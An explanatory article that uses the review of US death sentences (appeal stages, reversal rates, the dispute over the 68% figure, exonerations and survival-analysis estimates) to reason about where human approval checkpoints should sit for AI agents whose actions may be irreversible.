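# Scaling human review to the irreversibility of an AI system's actions: what review in death penalty cases shows

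## Irreversible decisions, review stages and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. Companies let agents edit records, delete files, move money and write to customers, and some of these actions can't be undone. A common proposal is to let an agent act freely when a mistake would be easy to reverse and to require human review before it does anything else. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in death penalty cases for decades. Before a state executes a prisoner, a series of courts and officials can stop the execution, and researchers have documented what they do in unusual detail.

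An online shop might give an AI agent a complaint about a missing parcel. The agent reads the customer's order history, edits the delivery address on file, refunds $180, and emails the customer's name, address and purchases to the courier, an outside firm. If staff have time to review only one of these steps before it happens, which should it be?

The email is probably the hardest action to reverse, because the shop cannot undo it once the courier's staff have read it. Reading the order history changes nothing, and the shop keeps old versions of its records, so it can fix a bad edit in a minute. A refund to the wrong person is harder to fix because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it, though it can live with the loss.

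Now suppose the agent made its mistake at the start, by opening the record of a different customer with the same surname. The edit, the refund and the email are then all wrong, but the email is polite, goes to the right courier, and matches the opened record in every detail. A reviewer who sees only the email will approve it. To catch the error, the reviewer also needs the original complaint and a reason to compare it with the email. Choosing which step to review therefore doesn't settle what the reviewer should look at. Much of the law on death penalty cases concerns what each reviewer may look at.

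### The basic terms

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo or compensate for afterwards. Compensation is part of the definition because people can pay for many losses that they can't reverse. The shop absorbs its lost $180. A state can't give an innocent prisoner ten years back, but it can release the prisoner and pay compensation. *Federal Habeas Corpus* (2024), a legal overview that the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress, describes a wrongful execution as "beyond any semblance of correction or compensation".

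Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on how the software tool works and what a rollback costs in practice, regardless of who authorised it. A manager's sign-off, for example, doesn't make a sent email easier to take back.

A review stage is a point at which someone other than the first decision-maker can stop or overturn a decision. For an AI agent, this is usually an approval point, where the agent must stop until a reviewer allows or refuses its next action. Safin and Balta use "checkpoint" for a pause at a set step in the work, however confident the agent is, where the reviewer can approve, reject or correct. They contrast it with escalation, where the agent itself decides when to stop and ask. Escalation takes less of people's time, but it depends on the agent detecting a problem. The shop's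 agent had a complete and plausible record open, so there was no sign of a problem for it to detect.

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a right decision that the reviewer stops or overturns. If 1,000 emails come up for approval and 20 are wrong, a reviewer might stop 15 of the 20, a catch rate of 75%, and also stop 49 of the 980 good ones. More than three quarters of the 64 stopped emails would then be fine. Someone who knew only that the reviewer had stopped 64 of the 1,000 emails could not work out the catch rate or the number of false alarms. Court records have the same limitation. They show how many death sentences judges overturned, but nobody has a complete list of the sentences that were wrong.

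### One death sentence, from trial to clemency

Each state runs its own courts, so the steps for reviewing a death sentence vary. The example here is Texas, because the Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Capital Punishment Appellate Guidebook* (2018) lists the state's steps in order.

The trial takes place before a jury in a state district court. Lawyers for each side call witnesses and present exhibits, and the jury first decides whether the prosecution has proved capital murder beyond a reasonable doubt. If it has, the jurors answer a set of special questions in a punishment phase, and their answers determine whether the sentence is death or life imprisonment. The jury can therefore acquit, or convict and in effect choose life, based on what it has seen and heard for itself, which no later court is quite as free to do.

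The next stage is the direct appeal, the first review of the conviction and sentence by a higher state court. In Texas this appeal is automatic and goes straight to the Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court. Nearly all states have the same rule, as *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000), a statistical study of appeals in capital cases, explains. The judges read the trial record (the court documents, the exhibits and a transcript of the testimony) and written arguments from both sides. In most cases they also hear the lawyers speak, but they don't hear witnesses. Minor errors at the trial aren't enough for a reversal. Liebman and colleagues describe the test as error that seriously undermined the reliability of the outcome or otherwise harmed the defendant. The court can affirm, or it can reverse the conviction, the sentence or both, which may mean a new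 trial or a new sentencing. A defendant who loses can ask the US Supreme Court to take the case, but it usually refuses.

Some faults do not appear in the trial record. The police may have hidden evidence that pointed to someone else. Liebman and colleagues give the examples of a juror who lied during jury selection and a bailiff who quietly urged the jury to convict. Often the fault is that the defendant's own lawyer, who was also responsible for raising objections, failed to investigate. State post-conviction review, which Texas calls state habeas, exists for claims like these and can consider facts from outside the trial record. In most states, prisoners may use it only for constitutional claims that they could not have raised on direct appeal.

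Some of the people who decide at this stage already know the case. A Texas prisoner files the application in the court that convicted him. That court may hold a hearing, then makes findings of fact and recommends an answer to the Court of Criminal Appeals, which usually has the direct appeal before it at the same time. Only the higher court can overturn the conviction or sentence, but according to the *Capital Punishment Appellate Guidebook* it normally bases its decision on the trial court's findings. Accepting an earlier decision-maker's findings or conclusions in this way is called deference. The alternative is fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo* review, where the reviewer decides the question again from the evidence.

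After the state courts, a prisoner can seek federal habeas review, in which a US District Court decides whether the state is holding him in breach of the US Constitution or other federal law. The review does not cover mistakes of state law. A prisoner who loses can seek a further appeal, in Texas to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. He must first have put his claims to the state courts, and he normally gets one petition. Federal judges work mainly from the state courts' record, and a 1996 statute limits how freely they may disagree with state judges. To challenge a state court's findings with new evidence, the Congressional Research Service explains, a prisoner has to show that nobody could have discovered the evidence earlier, or that the Supreme Court has since announced a new constitutional rule that applies to old cases. Even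 then, the judge may decline to hear the evidence. If the prisoner wins, the court overturns the conviction or sentence, and the state may have to retry or resentence him.

The U.S. Supreme Court has not held that a death row prisoner can win federal habeas relief by showing that he is innocent, if nothing was constitutionally wrong with his conviction. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), a Texas prisoner brought new evidence of innocence, and the Court said he could seek clemency, which it called the traditional "fail safe" for such claims.

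Through clemency, executive officials can commute a death sentence, almost always to life imprisonment, wipe out the conviction with a pardon, or delay the execution with a reprieve. They can weigh things that no court could consider. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Clemency and the Death Penalty* counts nine death penalty states where the governor decides alone and eight where the governor receives non-binding advice. In seven others the governor can act only if a board or advisory group recommends it, and in four a board decides without the governor. The Texas governor, for example, needs a recommendation from the Board of Pardons and Paroles. Judges have mostly declined to review how these officials decide, although a Georgia judge blocked a clemency hearing in December 2025 over a board member's possible conflict of interest.

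Officials with that much freedom often grant clemency for reasons other than error. In March 2026 Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, commuted the death sentence of Charles Burton two days before his execution date. The state and the defence agreed that another man had fired the fatal shot in the robbery, and Ivey's reason was that Burton was going to be executed and the shooter was not. In November the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, announced that he was commuting all 548 death sentences in his state because he objected to executions as such. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Clemency* page calls this the largest such act in American history. *Gavin Newsom Issues Commutations for All 548 Californians Facing Execution* (Castellano, 2026) reports that the grant needs a state court's approval. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Clemency Process by State*, California's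 governor can't commute the sentence of anyone with two felony convictions unless the state supreme court recommends it, with at least four judges agreeing.

All of this happens before the execution, whereas most other prisoners serve their sentences while the later reviews run. The execution is delayed for review, but the prisoner sometimes has to fight for the delay. In Texas a court may set an execution date between stages, partly to make the prisoner file the next appeal on time, and the next court then has to suspend it. Liebman and colleagues report that a prisoner has no automatic right to such a suspension during federal habeas review and must show a substantial constitutional claim to get one. An approval point for an AI agent has the opposite default, because the action doesn't happen if the reviewer does nothing.

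### "Death is different"

The classic argument for taking extra care over death sentences comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). North Carolina law made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson, who said one of his companions had forced him to come, stayed in a car as a lookout while two other men went into a convenience store and one of them shot the cashier. Once the jury convicted him, neither his part in the crime nor anything about his life could affect the sentence. The Court set aside his death sentence. In reasoning that lawyers shorten to "death is different", three justices wrote that death, because it is final, differs in kind from any prison term, and that this creates "a corresponding difference in the need for reliability" when a court decides that death is the right punishment in a particular case.

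Only three of the nine justices joined that reasoning in the case. Two more voted for the same result because they thought every death sentence was unconstitutional, and four dissented. Justice Rehnquist, one of the dissenters, objected that the three were turning a ban on cruel and unusual punishments into a source of procedural rules, with no support in earlier cases.

The three justices in *Woodson* mostly wanted a fuller first decision rather than more review. They wanted whoever makes that decision to consider the defendant's character and record, and the circumstances of the crime. They did care about review, and complained that North Carolina's law gave judges no way to check an arbitrary jury. But on their account, better review begins with a first decision that follows standards somebody else can check. Liebman and colleagues trace the extra layer of review, automatic appeals, instead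 to *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case that struck down the death penalty laws then in force, and to later rulings in which the Court suggested that state high courts must review every death sentence.

The three justices also noted that when death was the automatic sentence, American juries had often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty, because they thought the punishment too harsh. The severity of the sentence had therefore affected the verdict before any reviewer saw the case.

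A similar intuition about finality makes people want a human to review the shop's email to the courier. Whether that intuition is a good guide depends partly on whether more review stages mean fewer errors, and on whether people should review an agent's actions more when they are harder to undo. A second member of staff who also saw only the email would approve it, as the first did, so the number of stages can't be all that matters. The email was the only step nobody could undo, but the agent went wrong when it opened the record, and reading is as easy to undo as anything an agent does.

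## How often each review stage overturns death sentences

The fullest count of how often each stage overturns death sentences comes from Liebman and colleagues, who studied the years 1973 to 1995. The study began in 1991, when the chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee asked Liebman how often prisoners won capital habeas cases. Nobody kept a list of these cases, so Liebman and a group of law students built one from published court opinions, a quarterly census of death row and conversations with lawyers who knew the cases in their states. The project later expanded to include the state courts.

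### Following 100 death sentences through the courts

State courts imposed about 5,760 death sentences in those 23 years. By the end of 1995, state high courts had finished the direct appeal in 4,578 cases and overturned the conviction, the sentence or both in 1,885 (41%) of them.

The figures for state post-conviction review are much less reliable. Many of these cases begin and end in trial courts, which almost never publish their decisions. The researchers found 248 reversals but couldn't find out how many cases the courts had decided. They divided the 248 by all the cases in their 28 main states that had got past direct appeal, as if the courts had already ruled on every one. The result, 10%, is a minimum, because many of those cases were still undecided and the list of reversals was incomplete. If courts had decided only 70% of the cases, the rate would be about 13%.

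Federal judges had finished habeas review in 599 cases by October 1995, and they overturned 237, or 40%.

| Stage | Cases decided | Overturned | Rate | Out of 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 4,578 | 1,885 | 41% | 41 overturned, 59 left |
| State post-conviction review | unknown | at least 248 | at least 10% | 6 overturned, 53 left |
| Federal habeas review | 599 | 237 | 40% | 21 overturned, 32 left |

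The last column applies the three rates in turn to 100 death sentences. State high courts overturn 41 on direct appeal. State post-conviction courts overturn 10% of the remaining 59, or about 6. Federal judges then overturn 40% of the remaining 53, or about 21. In all, 68 of the 100 are overturned, which is the study's best-known figure.

The 68% is a projection of how many out of 100 death sentences will be overturned if every stage keeps overturning cases at the rate it has so far. People often misread it as the share of the 5,760 sentences that courts had already overturned. By the end of 1995, courts had overturned 2,370 of them, which is also 41%. States had executed 313 prisoners, and most of the other cases were still under review, including 1,182 that had not finished the direct appeal.

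State judges made 90% of the reversals, which is natural because they see all the cases first. Federal judges reviewed sentences that two sets of state courts had already had the chance to throw out, and they had fewer permitted grounds for reversal than state judges did. Surprisingly, they still overturned almost the same share as state high courts had on direct appeal.

### What counted as a serious error

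Liebman and colleagues counted an error only if a court overturned a conviction or sentence because of it. On direct appeal, courts normally did this only if someone had discovered the error, the defence lawyer had objected to it at the trial, in a request for a new trial and again on appeal, and the error was harmful, meaning that it probably affected the outcome or was of a kind that almost always does. At the federal stage, the error also had to violate the US Constitution. It couldn't concern an illegal search, and from 1989 onwards it generally couldn't depend on a new legal rule.

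The count therefore left out many errors that courts acknowledged. Anthony Porter was on death row in Illinois, and the state's supreme court treated the errors at his trial as harmless because it found the evidence of his guilt "overwhelming". Illinois released him after another man confessed.

The study has data on causes only for state post-conviction reversals. In 37% of these, the defence lawyer had done the job extremely badly, typically by never looking for evidence that the defendant was innocent or did not deserve death. Another 16% to 19% were due to misconduct by police and prosecutors, mostly hiding evidence of the same kind. Faulty jury instructions caused 20%, and biased judges or jurors a few per cent. So more than half of the reversals came from the two causes that tend to keep evidence from the jury. A court that reads only the trial record will usually miss such evidence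 too, just as a second staff member who sees only the online shop's email will miss the wrong customer record. Direct appeals are limited to the trial record, so they may well turn up a different mix of errors.

In the same group of cases, the researchers knew the retrial results for 301 post-conviction reversals up to April 2000. In 247 of them (82%), the defendant received a sentence below death or no sentence, and in the other 54 the defendant received a death sentence again. The 247 include 22 defendants (7% of the 301) who were cleared of the capital crime when the prosecutor dropped the murder charge, a judge dismissed it or a jury rejected it.

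Liebman and colleagues apply these percentages to all 68 overturned sentences in their group of 100, which gives 56 people who receive an outcome less severe than death, including 5 found not guilty. This step is shaky because most of the 68 sentences were overturned on direct appeal, and the study has no retrial data for direct appeals. A lighter sentence the second time also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. *How The Death Penalty At 50 Is Far More Broken* (2026), an analysis of death sentences since 1972 by the news organisation The Marshall Project, describes prosecutors who accepted a guilty plea in exchange for a life sentence after a reversal, sometimes decades after the crime. They may have done so because a second capital trial would cost too much.

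### The dispute over the 68% figure

Within months of the study's publication, Latzer and Cauthen (2000) criticized it in *Capital Appeals Revisited* for combining reversals of the conviction, which reopen the question of guilt, with reversals of the death sentence alone. When they separated the two, they found that courts had overturned only about 27% of capital convictions, and that the great majority of those defendants were later convicted again. They still thought there were too many reversals in capital cases.

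Liebman, Fagan and West replied in *Death Matters* (2000) that reliability matters more when the punishment is death, in choosing the sentence as much as in reaching the verdict. They added in a further reply, *Death is the Whole Ball Game*, that once a court overturns a death sentence the case is no longer capital, so the system has failed at its central aim even if the prisoner committed the murder.

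Which side is right depends on how the 68% figure is used. A measure of whether review stops unlawful executions has to count sentencing errors, because executing a guilty person who should have received a life sentence is as irreversible as any other execution. But it is a serious mistake to read 68% as the rate at which juries convict innocent people, and the study's language about flawed verdicts makes that mistake easy.

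Later data confirm that most reversals concern the sentence. By the end of 2013, courts had overturned 3,194 of the death sentences imposed since 1973. They overturned only the sentence in 1,781 cases (56%) and the conviction in 890 (28%), according to *Most death penalty sentences are overturned. Here's why that matters*, a Good Authority article by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and a former student. In 2023, courts overturned 30 death sentences and 4 capital convictions, according to the US government's annual count, *Capital Punishment, 2023* (Snell, 2025).

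In the remaining 523 cases, 16% of the total, a court struck down the law under which the state had sentenced the prisoner. James Woodson's death sentence was overturned this way. The trial judge had followed the law as it then stood, so even a perfectly careful trial would have ended in reversal. VanGrack (2001), in *Serious Error with "Serious Error"*, a legal note on the Liebman study, argues that reversals throughout the period can reflect a later change in the legal standard, since the Supreme Court kept revising the rules for capital cases through the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s. Liebman's team limited their 2002 follow-up report to sentences under laws that had survived.

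VanGrack also objects that the researchers had not released their data, so nobody else could repeat the analysis, and that they defined important variables, including "serious error", vaguely. Another accusation is that they dropped Virginia from their comparison of states because it didn't fit their theory. That seems overstated, since Virginia appears in the study's tables and the text discusses at length why its numbers are so low. The complaint about unreleased data is more serious. VanGrack argues that the study's evidence doesn't establish its conclusions, not that the conclusions are false.

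The other main criticism is about the arithmetic. Latzer and Cauthen (2001) argue in *Another Recount* that the right figure is 52% rather than 68%, because each stage's reversals should be divided by all the cases available for review at that stage, not just those the courts had decided. This is equivalent to dividing the 2,370 reversals by the 4,578 cases that had finished direct appeal. This method counts cases still waiting for a federal judge as upheld, so the figure can only rise as courts decide them. Using 68% means assuming that the waiting cases will turn out like the decided ones. Only 599 cases had finished federal review, about 22% of those that survived direct appeal, and the cases that finished first may not resemble the rest.

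The reversal rate can depend heavily on which cases the denominator includes. Liebman and colleagues cite Justice Department figures on the 263 people whom states sentenced to death in 1989. By the end of 1998, courts had overturned 78 of those sentences, states had carried out 13, and 160 were still under review. Courts had therefore overturned 76% of the 103 finished cases but only 30% of the whole group. The 76% is probably too high as a forecast, because a reversal can finish a case at the first stage while an execution has to wait for the last, so cases that finish early are more likely to be reversals. Liebman and colleagues avoided most of this bias in their 68% figure by calculating a separate rate for each stage. The 68% is therefore the better forecast of the two, and the 52% is a sound minimum.

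### Death sentences up to the end of 2025

A newer source, Baumgartner's *US Death-Sentence Census, 1972–2025* (2026), covers the whole modern period and lists 9,052 death sentences, from the Supreme Court's *Furman* decision in June 1972 to the end of 2025. For each case, it records the first death sentence and the final outcome or current status. The totals below come from *Epic Fail*, a June 2026 summary by the Death Penalty Information Center, and the percentages are shares of the 9,052.

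| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by a court | more than 3,700 | 41% |
| Still on death row | about 2,000 | 22% |
| Executed | 1,654 | 18% |
| Died of natural causes or suicide | more than 800 | 9% |
| Clemency | more than 400 | 4% |
| Exonerated | about 200 | 2% |
| Other outcomes and rounding | about 300 | 3% |

Governor Newsom's commutations in California came after this count. If the state court approves them, up to 548 people will move from the second row to the fifth.

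The census records only the last outcome, so it omits reversals that did not last. Curtis Flowers faced the death penalty at six trials in Mississippi for the same crime, and received it more than once, before prosecutors dropped the charges. He appears in the census once, as an exoneration. If the state had executed him after one of the later trials, he would appear only as an execution. The 41% is therefore the share of sentences that courts removed permanently, and the share that a court overturned at some point must be higher.

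How much higher is unclear, because two published figures are hard to reconcile. Baumgartner's guide to the data says that over 70% of death sentences are later overturned on appeal, but gives no count. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Penalty Census*, which lists every sentence and so counts a person like Flowers several times, puts the share that courts reversed at 49.9%. Seventy per cent of 9,052 is more than 6,300 reversals, while half of the Center's list, which has fewer than 10,000 entries, is about 5,000.

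The census helps with the dispute over the 68% figure. If 82% of overturned sentences end in something less than death, Liebman's figures imply that courts eventually remove 56 of every 100 death sentences for good, and Latzer and Cauthen's imply about 43. In the census, reversals and exonerations account for about 43% of all 9,052 cases, and about 55% of the roughly 7,050 that have left death row. So after 30 more years, the two sides' estimates still mark the ends of the range, and the gap between them still depends mostly on what happens to the people who remain on death row. The match is partly luck, since the census includes the early cases in which courts struck down the whole law.

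### What a reversal rate can show

A reviewer's reversal rate mixes together the quality of the decisions that arrive and the quality of the reviewing. Written out, it is:

reversal rate = (share of decisions that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of right decisions overturned)

Court records give only the rate at which each stage overturns death sentences. A low rate can mean that few decisions were wrong or that the reviewer missed most of the wrong ones, and a high rate can mean that the reviewer is overturning good decisions.

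Virginia's low reversal rate is hard to interpret. The state's supreme court overturned 10% of death sentences on direct appeal between 1973 and 1995, compared with 41% nationally and 67% in Wyoming. Liebman and colleagues say Virginia's trials may have been unusually good or its judges may have tolerated more error, but they don't decide between the two. A later American Bar Association report, cited by Good Authority, found problems in Virginia with jury instructions, access to DNA testing and the sharing of evidence with the defence. Those problems make the first explanation harder to believe, but don't rule it out.

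The same federal appeals court made nearly all the final habeas decisions for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, yet the reversal rates were 37%, 45% and 65% respectively. Since many of the same judges were involved, the cases themselves probably differed. Georgia's supreme court had overturned only 35% of sentences on direct appeal, compared with 49% in Florida and 55% in Alabama. It may therefore have left more errors for the federal judges to find, though three states are too few to prove this.

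Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina share a federal appeals court, and all three had federal reversal rates less than half the national average. Their state high courts differed widely on direct appeal, overturning 61% of death sentences in North Carolina, 54% in South Carolina and 10% in Virginia. If a low federal rate meant only that the state court had already removed the errors, Virginia's federal rate should have been higher than the Carolinas'. Liebman and colleagues conclude that the federal appeals court was reluctant to find error in any state's cases.

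Reversal rates seem to be higher when the original decisions are worse. In the follow-up report, *Getting to Death*, Fagan, Liebman and colleagues (2002) compared states and years and found that courts overturned a larger share of death sentences where officials sought the penalty more often relative to the number of homicides, and where they used it for less serious murders. They also linked reversals to overburdened and underfunded state courts. These are correlations, but they are what we would expect if weaker cases produce more errors.

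Changes over time are harder to interpret. *Justice Delayed*, a study of 1,676 direct appeals in 14 states between 1992 and 2002, found a reversal rate of 26.3%, compared with 41% for the earlier period. Trials may have improved, judges may have become less willing to treat errors as harmful, or the 14 states may have been unusual. The fall in federal relief after Congress restricted habeas review in 1996 is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

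Reversals at a late stage mostly show how well the earlier stages worked. State courts overturned 47 of the 68 overturned sentences in the group of 100, and federal judges overturned the other 21. If all 68 were flawed from the start, the two state stages together missed at least 21 of them, or about three in ten, and more if the federal judges also overlooked some. This reasoning fails where the law changed or new evidence emerged between the state and federal rulings, because the state judges could not have caught those errors.

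How many of the 32 surviving sentences were flawed depends on the share of flawed sentences that federal judges caught, which nobody has measured. If they caught 80%, the 21 sentences they overturned came from about 26 flawed ones, and about 5 of the 32 survivors were flawed. If they caught only 50%, 42 of the 53 sentences that reached them were flawed, including about 21 of the survivors. At 40%, the lowest rate that fits the data, all 32 survivors would be flawed, and at 100% none would be.

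These calculations assume that every federal reversal was correct. If federal judges wrongly overturned 10% of the sound sentences, the number of flawed sentences that survive review falls only slightly, from 5 to between 4 and 5 in the first case and from 21 to 20 in the second. The calculations also assume that the 599 cases with a federal decision were typical of all the cases that would reach that stage. A sentence counts as "flawed" here if it contained an error for which federal law would require reversal. Most prisoners with flawed sentences may well be guilty of murder, and an innocent prisoner whose trial broke no constitutional rule would count as soundly sentenced. Estimating how many innocent people the courts missed requires a different method, which starts from exonerations.

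Latzer and Cauthen accuse Liebman and colleagues of treating a 68% reversal rate as a 68% risk that any given execution is wrongful. They are right that this does not follow, because the sentences that courts overturned may differ from those they upheld. In the example, about 17% of the sentences that survive review are flawed with the better reviewers, and 66% with the worse ones. The share would therefore reach 68% only if federal judges missed about half of the flawed sentences they reviewed.

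The catch rate also probably differs between kinds of error. Any judge can find a faulty jury instruction in the transcript, but someone has to investigate to discover a witness whom nobody interviewed. The Marshall Project attributes many of the reversals since the 1970s to a network of specialist defence lawyers who sent out investigators and combed through old transcripts. Without such lawyers, judges would have had fewer errors to rule on, and the reversal rate would have been lower even if the trials had just as many errors.

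## What exonerations show about errors the stages missed

Exonerations give more direct evidence than reversal rates about the innocent people the courts missed. A convicted person is exonerated when officially cleared by an acquittal, the dismissal of the charges or a pardon on grounds of innocence. The Death Penalty Information Center counts 203 people in 30 states exonerated after a death sentence since 1973. The latest is Jermaine Wright, whom Delaware sentenced to death in 1992 for killing a liquor store clerk and for whom a judge ordered a certificate of innocence in July 2026, according to the center's *Jermaine "Marlow" Wright, Former Delaware Death Row Prisoner, is 203rd Person Exonerated* (2026).

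People on the list spent an average of 13 years under a death sentence. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that the wait for exoneration is growing and reached a record average of 38.7 years for those cleared in 2024. That record comes from only three people, and one of them, Kerry Max Cook, had been out of prison since 1999. The average would also have risen somewhat anyway, because nobody sentenced to death after 1973 could have waited 38 years before 2011. Still, the old cases show that an error can go uncorrected through decades of review.

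### Who found the errors

The table gives ten of the most recent cases from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Description of Innocence Cases*.

| Person and state | Convicted | Cleared | What helped to undo the conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermaine Wright, Delaware | 1992 | 2026 | Withheld evidence about an informant and about an attempted robbery at another shop |
| Elwood Jones, Ohio | 1996 | 2025 | Thousands of withheld pages, including a hepatitis B test |
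| Kerry Max Cook, Texas | 1978 | 2024 | Another suspect took back his testimony |
| Larry Roberts, California | 1983 | 2024 | A witness admitted lying and said investigators had threatened him |
| Daniel Gwynn, Pennsylvania | 1995 | 2024 | Prosecutors reinvestigated when he sought federal habeas relief |
| Robert Melock, Illinois | 1989 | 2023 | His lawyers gained access to the prosecution's file |
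| Glynn Simmons, Oklahoma | 1975 | 2023 | The surviving victim had also identified other people |
| John Huffington, Maryland | 1981 | 2023 | A federal review found the hair evidence unsound |
| Noel Montalvo, Pennsylvania | 2003 | 2023 | A judge ruled that his lawyer had defended him badly |
| Jesse Johnson, Oregon | 2004 | 2023 | Defence investigators interviewed a neighbour who had seen another man flee |

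In eight of the ten cases, police or prosecutors had kept evidence from the defence. In the other two, Johnson's and Montalvo's, the courts faulted the defence lawyer.

Melock's case shows that a review of the trial record can find a real error and still miss evidence outside the record. In 1992 the Illinois Supreme Court overturned his conviction for murdering his grandmother. A polygraph examiner had falsely told him that he had failed the test, he then confessed, and the trial judge had not let the jury hear how the confession came about. A second jury convicted him in 1993, he received 85 years in prison, and his later appeals failed. Thirty years after that, a unit in the local prosecutor's office that re-examines old convictions took up the case, and his lawyers got to see the prosecution's file. It contained a jail log, which was not in the material the judges reviewed in 1992. The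 log showed that an informant who claimed to have heard Melock confess had not been in the jail at the same time as him.

Official misconduct played a part in 141 of the first 200 death row exonerations, and perjury or false accusations in 127, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The 200th Exoneration Underscores Critical Flaws in the U.S. Criminal Legal System*. DNA evidence exists in about 17% of the cases. In the rest, a witness recanted, the real killer confessed, or a new lawyer spent years on a closed case. Journalism students helped to free Anthony Porter, the Illinois prisoner whose state supreme court had called the errors at his trial harmless. His case is now disputed because in 2014 prosecutors released the man who had confessed to the murders, citing the methods the students' investigator had used to get the confession.

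Courts still had to make the final decision in most of these cases, and the review stages gave prisoners somewhere to bring new evidence and years to look for it. But most of the searching happened outside the routine process. Gross and O'Brien (2008), in *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction*, write that release seems to depend heavily on luck. They point out that if anyone had a reliable way to recognise an innocent defendant, the jury would have used it at the trial.

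### What counts as an exoneration

The Death Penalty Information Center's list of exonerations began with 48 names in a 1993 report by congressional staff, according to the Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty*. To be added today, a person must have been sentenced to death and later been acquitted of all charges related to the crime, had prosecutors dismiss all those charges, or received a full pardon based on evidence of innocence. An acquittal or a dismissal doesn't require anyone to decide that the person is innocent.

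Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection in *Kansas v. Marsh*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about Kansas's death penalty law. He argued that such lists confuse legal error with innocence, that the system is correcting itself when it frees an innocent prisoner, and that the numbers were too small to suggest a serious risk. Other critics object that researchers depend on press reports and that reporters prefer accounts in which the state convicted the wrong person.

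Some entries fit the first complaint. California's attorney general declined to retry Larry Roberts because so many witnesses had died or grown old, and Oregon prosecutors dropped the case against Jesse Johnson because time had passed and critical evidence was no longer available. Neither office declared its defendant innocent. By contrast, the highest criminal court in Texas ruled that Kerry Max Cook was innocent.

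Gross, Jacoby and colleagues (2005), in *Exonerations in the United States 1989 Through 2003*, concede that they learned of many cases from the media. But they say that in the great majority of cases nobody disputed the person's innocence by the end, because courts and prosecutors are very reluctant to reopen a closed case and seldom do so without compelling evidence. They add that some officials continue to doubt the person's innocence even then.

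Later evidence has occasionally settled a doubtful entry on the Center's list. Robert Springsteen, one of the suspects in the murder of four teenage girls at an Austin yogurt shop, became number 139 after Texas prosecutors dropped the charges against him in 2009. Inside Edition's *Man Freed After Death Sentence in Yogurt Shop Murder Case Speaks Out* (2025) reported that police announced in September 2025 that new DNA evidence identified another man as the killer. Springsteen was formally declared innocent the following February. In one known case in the other direction, a man was removed from the list after a third trial ended in his conviction for murders committed in 1985.

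The criteria also leave out people who may well be innocent. Justin Wolfe spent more than a decade on Virginia's death row and once came within days of an execution date. A judge threw out his murder conviction in September 2026 after the only witness tying him to the shooting recanted (Boone, 2026, *Judge vacates Virginia man's murder conviction; he walks free after 25 years*). Wolfe went free under a deal that included pleas on marijuana and robbery charges. Richard Glossip of Oklahoma pleaded guilty in November to being an accessory after the fact, while maintaining his innocence of the murder. The exoneration count in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* stayed at 203 after both deals.

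An innocent prisoner has good reason to accept such an offer. The Delaware Supreme Court overturned Wright's conviction in 2014, and two years later he accepted one, pleading no contest to second-degree murder so that he could go home. It took him another ten years to qualify for the list. Montalvo is on the list even though he pleaded guilty to tampering with evidence, so the rule for inclusion isn't perfectly clear.

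Another case may soon test the criteria. On December 8, 2026, a Utah judge dismissed the murder charge against Douglas Carter, who had spent decades on death row, after DNA tests failed to link him to the killing. *Utah judge throws out murder case against man* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that prosecutors may refile the charge.

### Estimating how many innocent people receive death sentences

A list of known exonerations gives, at best, a minimum number of false convictions. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) tried to estimate the full number among the 7,482 people American courts sentenced to death from January 1973 through 2004. They used Justice Department records to find out what had happened to each person and the Center's list to identify the exonerations.

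| Status at the end of 2004 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died of suicide or natural causes on death row | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% figure underestimates how many were innocent. Exonerations took about ten years on average, and many of the people on death row in 2004 had arrived only a year or two earlier. Most prisoners also leave death row before anyone has finished investigating their cases, usually because a court reduces the sentence to life, and their chance of exoneration then falls sharply.

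Medical researchers face the same problem when patients join a study at different times and some drop out before it ends. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient only for the time researchers could observe them. Gross and colleagues applied this method to prisoners under threat of execution, treating exoneration the way a medical study treats a patient's death.

Suppose a state sentences 1,000 people to death. It exonerates 10 of them in the first ten years, and courts then resentence another 490 to life. That leaves 500 on death row, and the state exonerates 10 of them in the next ten years. The raw exoneration rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. But the chance of exoneration was 1% in the first decade and 2% in the second for those still on death row. The chance of going through both decades without being exonerated is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, so the estimated exoneration rate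 is about 3%. This estimate assumes that the 490 would have had the same 2% chance in the second decade if they had stayed on death row.

The general formula, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimator, is:

estimated rate = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of people still under threat of execution just before each exoneration date, and d is the number exonerated on that date. Gross and colleagues counted an exoneration as happening under threat if the proceedings that led to it began while the prisoner was on death row, which was true of 107 of the 117 exonerations. By 21.4 years after conviction, the estimated exoneration rate was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

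The interval accounts only for chance variation. The estimate also depends on the assumption that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is probably wrong. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent, since lawyers and judges look hardest at a case when an execution is close, and this would make 4.1% too high. But judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt sometimes reduce the sentence instead of freeing the prisoner, so resentenced prisoners were probably more likely to be innocent, which would make 4.1% too low.

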